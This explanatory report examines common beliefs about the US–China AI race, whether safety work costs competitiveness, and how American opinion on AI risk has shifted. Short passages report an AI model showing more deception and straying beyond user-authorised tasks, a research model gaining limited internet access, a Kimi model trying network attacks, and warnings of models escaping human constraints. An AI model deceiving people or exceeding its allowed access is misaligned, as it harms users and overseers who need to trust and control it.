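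Lags measured in months can also mislead. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024, and that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 8 points behind closed ones in early 2026. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch measured four. Progress may have sped up, or the method of matching models may account for the difference. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can match the trailing model to the next leading model above or below it, or compare trend lines fitted to both groups. Each choice gives a different number of months. And if the frontier is speeding up, a steady lag in months means a growing gap in ability.

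### Computing power, robots and everyday use

America's advantage in computing power is clearer than its advantage in models. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Chinese AI chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, and Chinese factories cannot buy the machines that make the most advanced chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power.

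China is making progress in AI chips too. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, a market where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips. But Chinese developers still want American hardware, and many have rented it abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts that access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or longer if it lost all overseas computing power.

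China's best claim to be ahead is in the use of AI. Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), ranks China first in robots and research publications, while the US leads in notable models (50 to 30) and private investment. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In October, a DeepSeek model was the most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. Low prices helped, but that advantage may be ending. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at about $1 per task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5.

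None of this proves that China uses AI more effectively across its economy. Robot counts leave out office software, and OpenRouter's data covers only the developers who use it. Chan himself says the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars.

### "China does not regulate AI"

The belief that China does not regulate AI is false. China began regulating AI in 2021 and was early to develop detailed rules, as Corvino and Li (2024) point out in *Survey*. The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, other rules have required companies to label AI-generated content.

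On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

A critic can still argue that Chinese rules focus on the wrong dangers. The 2023 measures exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public, and much of their text is about what a chatbot may say. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to attack computer networks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Corvino and Li found in 2024 that the Chinese government funded little research on AI safety. A correction should therefore say that China has binding AI rules, without implying that they cover everything American or European legislators worry about.

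Educated young Chinese don't seem to resent such rules either. Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at the two leading universities in Beijing, and 85.3% agreed that the government should regulate AI. The survey could not rule out that some students gave the answer they thought the government wanted.

### "China is racing to build superhuman AI"

The evidence that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence is mixed. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim for it. They want to use AI throughout the economy, and the national "AI Plus" programme promotes it in manufacturing, health care, education and government. He described China as running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Limited computing power is one reason for these priorities, so they could change if China got more chips.

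But Chan also said that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI. China's leaders have shown signs of interest too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so a reader who sees only one translation may be too certain about what the leaders meant.

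A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government records and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were getting better at distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is clearly an effort to catch up, but a country that wanted only better factory software might do the same.

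In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The essay is good evidence that people close to the Party leadership take superhuman AI seriously, but it is little evidence of whether China will try to build it first.

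Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence largely an American invention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* more cautiously concludes that China is not obviously talking or behaving "at any rate in public" as if it were trying to get there first. The qualification matters because outsiders might not see a secret programme. Nobody has yet produced public evidence of one, so a politician who presents it as established fact goes too far. A critic who says that China has no interest in superhuman AI also claims more than the evidence supports.

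### "Whoever is first wins for good"

People who believe this usually expect AI to speed up its own development. If AI systems can do AI research, the country with the best systems improves them faster, and the improved systems do better research. A lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. The winner might then be able to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence, which would end nuclear deterrence.

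Leopold Aschenbrenner made a case for racing in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, a country that cares about safety has more reason to stay ahead.

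Recent figures support the first step of the argument, that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Huxiu reports that Claude models now lead 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%. The average OpenAI researcher's AI agents now do 5.7 working days of work each day, up from half a day. But it doesn't follow that each generation of models will speed up the next enough to leave a rival permanently behind.

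There are several reasons to doubt that winning the race would give a country a decisive and lasting advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. New ideas also take time to pass through procurement and production. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that spies could steal the leader's advantage and that better algorithms would eventually let others build similar systems on ordinary hardware. Companies can already copy some of a rival's progress through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs and falls in a legal grey zone. However, Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and The Business Times reports that American safeguards against it have helped delay the next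 flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI.

Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not attack before the US reached superintelligence and that Washington would then use its lead for safety. If the first country to reach superintelligence lost control of its system, neither country would have won.

The belief that a future lead in AI will be permanent is a forecast about a technology nobody has built. Past leads have not been permanent, but they don't settle whether a future one will be, because AI did little AI research for most of that time. A writer can correct a false statement about the size of today's lead, but has no basis for telling readers whether a future lead will last.

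### "This is an arms race like the nuclear one"

The nuclear comparison fits the fear on both sides quite well. Each country worries that the other will gain a decisive advantage, and each may treat the other's precautions as a threat. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Chan uses the same comparison for China's drive to make its own chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

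The comparison works less well for the technology. Inspectors can count missiles, but even specialists disagree about how far apart two AI models are. Governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret, while private companies develop AI for paying customers, and several Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. *Against racing to AGI* finds nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government has even allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *Beyond the AI Race*, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao points out that supply chains, researchers and open-source software still link the two rivals.

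The AI race looks more dangerous than the nuclear arms race in one respect, because an advanced AI system might pursue aims that its makers did not intend, whereas a nuclear weapon has no goals of its own. The two races also differ in that everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do by August 1945, while superintelligence is still theoretical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws on *The Most Dangerous Fiction* to suggest that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This could reduce the danger of war, since they would have less reason to attack a rival's AI programme, but they would also have less reason to guard against losing control of their own.

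People can accept the comparison without supporting a race, because the United States and the Soviet Union also set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements. Xiao wants the United States and China to start with similarly limited steps, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI accidents, which one side might mistake for attacks. A sceptic can reply that plans for international control of atomic energy ran into serious obstacles, and that nobody knows whether countries would accept the monitoring an AI agreement would need.

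### "There is no race at all"

The US and China do compete over AI, and people who dislike talk of a race can understate this. Both countries have announced an ambition to lead, China in its 2017 plan and the US in its 2025 Action Plan. The US restricts China's access to chips, and China is spending heavily to make its own. As Gul writes, Chinese companies compete "as ferociously with one another as with their overseas rivals". Even Xiao, who calls the story of an AI race "deeply misleading", accepts that the two countries compete and asks only that they manage shared risks separately from that competition.

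The unqualified belief that the two countries are not competing over chips, models and markets is false, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement about superintelligence does not support it.

### Verdicts in December 2026

| Belief | Verdict | Main evidence | How soon it may go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has the most capable AI models | False | American models hold the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, as Huxiu reports | Within weeks, after any major Chinese release |
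| China has more AI computing power | False | Chan on American spending and Chinese chip shortages | Probably not for a year or more |
| China is ahead in using AI | True for robots, disputed overall | Stanford's AI Index, as Caixin Global summarises it; no single measure covers the whole economy | About a year, when new figures appear |
| China does not regulate AI | False | The 2023 measures on generative AI; Corvino and Li on the start of regulation in 2021 | Years, though new laws may change the details within months |
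| China is racing to build superhuman AI | Disputed | Chan: policy aims at broad economic use, but some companies talk of AGI | Within months, if Beijing announces a new aim |
| Whoever is first wins for good | Disputed forecast | AI does a growing share of AI research, but rivals can copy and catch up | Unknown; events may settle it only after someone builds far more powerful AI |
| This is an arms race like the nuclear one | Disputed comparison | The mutual fear is similar; the secrecy, ownership and ease of counting are not | Within months, if governments take over or classify the leading projects |
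| There is no race at all | False | Both governments' published plans, and the US rule on overseas computing that The Business Times describes | Years, unless the two countries reach a broad agreement |

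## Checking whether safety costs competitiveness

"Safety rules will hand the lead to China" sounds like a single claim, but anyone who believes it has taken three steps:

1. Safety work slows a developer down.
2. That delay costs the developer's country its lead.
3. Losing the lead is worse than the danger the safety work would have reduced.

Each step in the argument can be false even if the previous one is true. A company may lose a month to testing while its country loses nothing, because another company at home is close behind. A country that does lose its lead may still have chosen well if the tests prevented a disaster.

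A correction can address false statements about past delays and their costs, and it can refute the claim that safety "always" reduces competitiveness, since one counterexample is enough. It can't settle what a new rule would do, which is a forecast, or the third step, which is partly a value judgement.

### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to explain why competitors might take risks that none of them wants. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

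A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The rival has the same incentive, so both teams keep cutting safety until the added risk of an accident would outweigh the better chance of winning.

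The two teams stop at *s* = 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, so neither does. Both teams expect half of what they would with complete safety, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

For any number of teams *n*, the result is:

risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*

The formula assumes that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when every team knows every team's capability. The table applies both results to four cases.

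| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Risk if nobody knows the capabilities | Risk if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so it gives less weight to the extra accidents it would cause by winning recklessly. With less enmity, a team loses less when its rival wins, so it has less reason to take risks. Doubling µ makes skill matter more, so cutting safety gives a smaller advantage.

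Knowing where rivals stand raises the risk because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. A team that knows it is far ahead can take full safety precautions, but on average the added risk in close races outweighs this benefit. Accurate news about a close race could therefore make the race more dangerous, though only if the developers learned something new from it.

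The model assumes that safety slows developers, so it isn't evidence for that claim. It calculates a developer's score by subtracting safety from capability, which means that adding safety always reduces speed. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real AI companies, so the 50% and 80% figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of danger.

### What more competitors do

Economic models give conflicting answers about the effect of adding competitors. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) found that danger requires at least two competitors, but that each additional one makes the players less reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) used different assumptions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the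 industry devotes a larger share of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Beyond a certain number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

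The same threshold affects whether giving firms more money or computing power makes AGI safer. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and precautions, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power to improve safety could therefore make AGI less safe.

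This model also suggests that a firm can be cautious without losing its place in the race. If one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. A rule that binds every firm can have the same effect, which gives companies a self-interested reason to ask for regulation. But a national law binds only the firms within its jurisdiction, and a foreign rival may not slow down in response.

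Developers describe the pressure in similar terms. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

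Anthropic's behaviour also fits. Its head, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

### What safety work has cost developers

OpenAI has published some of the clearest evidence that safety can slow a company down. In the summer of 2026 it suffered a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It also found early signs that Astra, a model in development, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release,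 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Tighter security for its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also began checking far more of its models' activity for signs of danger, and it estimates that the checks require about 20% as much computing as the activity they monitor. That percentage applies only to the monitored activity, not to all of the company's computing. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of the computing it uses to run models, the checks would add about 5% to that total.

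More delays came in the autumn. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

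The delay for customers may have been short. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have come out sooner without the stricter tests. The August pause may not have had its full effect yet. Altman said it would affect later releases, not the next ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

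These episodes support the claim that safety work slows developers, but they also show that weak safety slows them. The August pause followed a security breach, which Altman said had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Better protection beforehand would also have taken time and money, perhaps less than the pause did and perhaps more. A fair estimate of how much safeguards slow a company has to subtract the delays they prevent, and no company has published such an estimate.

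### Six weeks, or two to three days

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

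Six weeks is how much later one company starts one stage of work on one model, while two to three days is a forecasting model's estimate of how much later AI becomes dangerous. Much of the work leading to dangerous AI continues during the six weeks. Anthropic carries on its smaller-scale research, its existing models still help with that research, and the delayed model can include whatever the researchers discover in the meantime.

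A waiting period can also delay AI progress by more than its own length. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study the waits that Amodei had proposed before a new AI model may work on its successor. In their results, a 14-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait postponed it by 126 days.

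The total delay is longer than one wait because each new frontier model brings another, but shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI would take six more generations to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice the 37 in the forecast. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers even 84 days hopelessly short.

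Competitiveness depends on how much later Anthropic's next product will reach customers than it otherwise would have, compared with its rivals' products. Neither six-week figure measures that delay, so people who complain that Anthropic has thrown away six weeks of America's lead have misread the announcement, as have those who think it gave the world six more weeks to prepare.

### What regulation adds

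If a company would have done most of the safety work a law requires anyway, the law adds less to its costs than the full cost of that work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that matches its existing practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that some of those practices go beyond the law. For such a company, the extra burden may be mostly paperwork, reporting and less freedom to change its practices. A start-up without such practices would have to create them, with less revenue to pay for them.

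Direct estimates of what AI rules cost developers are scarce, but delays are easier to find. China's security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, but most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. That intervention targeted one company's products, so it is little guide to what a predictable testing rule would cost.

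*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, also gathers evidence from other industries. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In one survey, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. But Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40% by creating a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The median review time for new drugs in America fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years.

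Abiri takes the sandbox and the drug reviews as evidence that good rules can speed up innovation. But both examples compare faster regulation with slower regulation, not with no regulation, and a drug company still waits almost ten months. Firms in the sandbox also attracted more investment, but that may be partly due to which firms were admitted. The article also reports that 57% of institutional investors see regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but this figure comes from a survey about digital assets, not AI.

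The environmental evidence is more relevant because it addresses whether rules hurt competitiveness. According to Abiri, a meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. Abiri also cites a more cautious review, which concluded that rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. But car factories and power stations may be a poor guide to AI, an industry in which a few months matter. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, accepts that digital rules impose real costs on European companies, especially small ones, but attributes most of Europe's gap with America to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, and restrictive immigration and labour rules.

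### When safety helps a company compete

Some safety work improves the product. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts would object to those faults even if it had no interest in AI risk. IBM says the time it needed to clear outside data for use fell by 58% when it adopted common standards for recording where data comes from. IBM is reporting on its own programme, but some reduction is plausible because staff who know where data came from have less to investigate.

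Security is another example, because a developer whose model is stolen has paid for the training but lost the advantage. Stronger protection slows some research, as OpenAI found, but it also makes any lead last longer.

Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay either. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because Amodei published several proposals at once and the shares had fallen sharply the week before.

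Anthropic has long bet that customers and rivals would reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its head, Amodei (2026), describes the aim as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. But he also writes that he had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. So even a prominent advocate of competing on safety now thinks that some safety requires slower development.

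### From a company's delay to a country's lead

A country's position at the frontier depends on its best developer. If the leading American company stops for six weeks and a second American company is one week behind, the second company catches up after a week, and the country loses about one week of progress. If a law stopped every American developer for six weeks and Chinese developers kept going, the country would lose the full six weeks, or roughly a sixth of an eight-month lead.

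The loss also depends on the rules the rival faces. Chinese developers have their own safety rules to follow, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that some analysts in China fear the 2023 rules slow Chinese firms more than Western ones. American companies lose ground under an American rule only to the extent that it delays them more than Chinese rules delay Chinese companies.

The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test. OpenAI interrupted training and shelved a model, and Anthropic postponed its next one. In early December, American companies still led the Artificial Analysis index, by a wider margin than before, so the delays had not ended the US lead by then. They may still do so, because the scored models were trained mostly before the longest delays.

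Much longer delays could lose the United States its lead, as some of the strongest supporters of slowing down acknowledge. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The AI Futures Project therefore wants a pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement. If the attempt failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

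### Whether deregulation buys security

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has secured its lead. According to Abiri, this belief depends on three assumptions. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. The second, which Abiri confusingly calls "low drag", is that safety rules slow developers enough to matter. The third is that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

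Abiri cites the rapid spread of AI abilities as evidence against a lasting lead. Companies publish their models, researchers change jobs, and the cost of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in two years. Abiri also reports that America's lead on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in thirteen months. That evidence is now less convincing because the lead on other measures has widened again.

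The security argument also depends on this rapid spread. If a rival can copy an American advance within months, skipping safeguards gains the country only those months and makes a dangerous capability available to its enemies. Abiri's examples are automated disinformation and cyberattacks soon, help with biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. The paper's title refers to how each country's attempt to gain an advantage leaves all of them more exposed.

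The best reply is that leads are short but can still be valuable. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as securing critical infrastructure. In cyber defence, even months could matter. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If a hostile country will have an equally skilled hacking model in six months, defenders have those six months to find and repair flaws. The rapid spread of AI capabilities also weakens the case for one country holding back alone, because another may soon develop the dangerous ability it avoided.

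This reply is a good argument for staying ahead, but a weaker one for dropping any particular safeguard. Whether to drop a safeguard depends on how much delay it causes and what it prevents. A rule that delays a release by a week and keeps thieves away from the model could help the defenders more than releasing a week earlier, but a rule that delayed the defenders' own tools by six months would defeat its purpose.

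People can agree on all of these figures and still disagree about the policy. Suppose two officials both expect a safety rule to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and to raise the chance that their country comes second from 20% to 30%. If each percentage point of catastrophe risk counts as one unit of harm, the rule prevents 2 units. One official thinks coming second would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, so the rule causes 1 unit of harm and is worth having. The other thinks it would be half as bad, so the rule causes 5 units and is not worth having. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, *e* represents this judgment about how bad it is to lose, which teams have already made when the race begins.

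Delay also does harm that doesn't depend on any rival. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Nick Bostrom, one of the three who devised that race model, compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Considering only people alive today, many of whom advanced AI might save from illness and death, the paper finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, it favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a different conclusion, partly on the grounds that racing would increase the danger of nuclear conflict and make safety research less likely to succeed, but neither position is a misconception.

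### "Always" and "free"

Safety measures don't always make a country lose its lead. American developers accepted several delays in 2026, and the United States was still ahead in December. But safety does take resources, and OpenAI has used computing power and postponed research for it. People who say that safety always loses the lead, or that it is free, may mean something narrower and more defensible, such as that a long pause by one country alone would probably lose it the lead, or that some precautions make up for the resources they use. Both of these narrower claims are forecasts, and the evidence so far gives them reasonable support.

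## How opinions about AI risk form and change

Many Americans have no settled opinion about AI and form one when a pollster asks, so they may hear a correction before they hear the misconception. Others have grown more worried since 2021, and researchers can only partly explain why. Knowing how firm an audience's views are and what has changed them in the past helps when writing a correction.

### Opinions formed during the interview

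Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, around a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI. A third chose it when Pew asked whether China or the United States was ahead in AI.

Elected officials are often unsure too. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed county, city and township officials in 2022 and 2023. The officials answered "don't know" most often on the questions closest to the race claim, which asked about AI's effect on international conflicts (26%) and on the chance of a war between great powers (24%). Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

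People also know little about the technology. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or through a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer, even though a right answer could earn them 50 cents. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, so some people probably had a wrong idea of how chatbots work rather than no idea. In the same survey, the researchers asked for a short written opinion on how automation and AI were changing jobs, and 30% of the answers were "don't know" or too unclear to classify.

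Middle answers are another sign of unsettled opinion. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. Pew and Gallup let people say that the good and bad sides of AI were equal, and 37% and 52% did so. Only 9% in each survey gave a positive answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March 2026, and 34% said that AI would do more good than harm. The questions differed in other ways, but many of Quinnipiac's optimists would probably have chosen a middle answer if offered one. Some people, however, choose the middle after careful thought because they expect AI to bring both great benefits and great harm.

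In a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do. Their database holds about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and most of the questions cover only what people think. A person may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without feeling afraid of it or doing anything about it.

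### Concern since 2021

Because wording matters so much, only asking the same question repeatedly can show whether opinion has changed. Few surveys do this. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI as of April 2025. But Pew has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned.

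| Age group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between the surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. Overall concern has hardly changed since then, but only because opposite shifts among age groups offset each other. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

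The 2021 figure is the least certain, because Pew began that year's question with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Pew recorded almost no dip between 2023 and 2026, but the two series agree about young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

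Both questions are about AI in general, so they can't show whether more people now believe the race claim or the trade-off claim. Someone can become more worried about AI without changing their mind about either claim.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues asked local officials the same questions in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again about a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% of 524 officials to 74% of 504. With samples of that size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 6 points.

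Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so a different mix of parties in the second survey can't explain the whole change. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall impact up to 2100. The share expecting a good impact fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting a bad one rose from 35% to 55%.

Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect more such jumps as AI advances, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences during the same year.

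### The readings from autumn 2026

In one of the newest polls, the Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right.

A Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30 found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance at 1% may still be very concerned, given what is at stake, so the result doesn't mean that 73% expect such a disaster. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

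In the same poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards in answer to a question that included the words "even if it slows down AI development". They had heard that the standards might slow development, but not that a slowdown might let another country take the lead.

In all five surveys that Roser compared in November, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. 17% told Ipsos that AI was "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good". Roser left out polls that let anyone sign up, because their samples can be badly unrepresentative. Agreement among five random samples is good evidence that opinion leans negative, but the margin depends on the question asked.

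### Does using AI reassure people?

The share of Americans who told Gallup that they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Familiarity rose in every age group, and so did negative views. This evidence doesn't support the simple idea that people fear AI less once they have used it.

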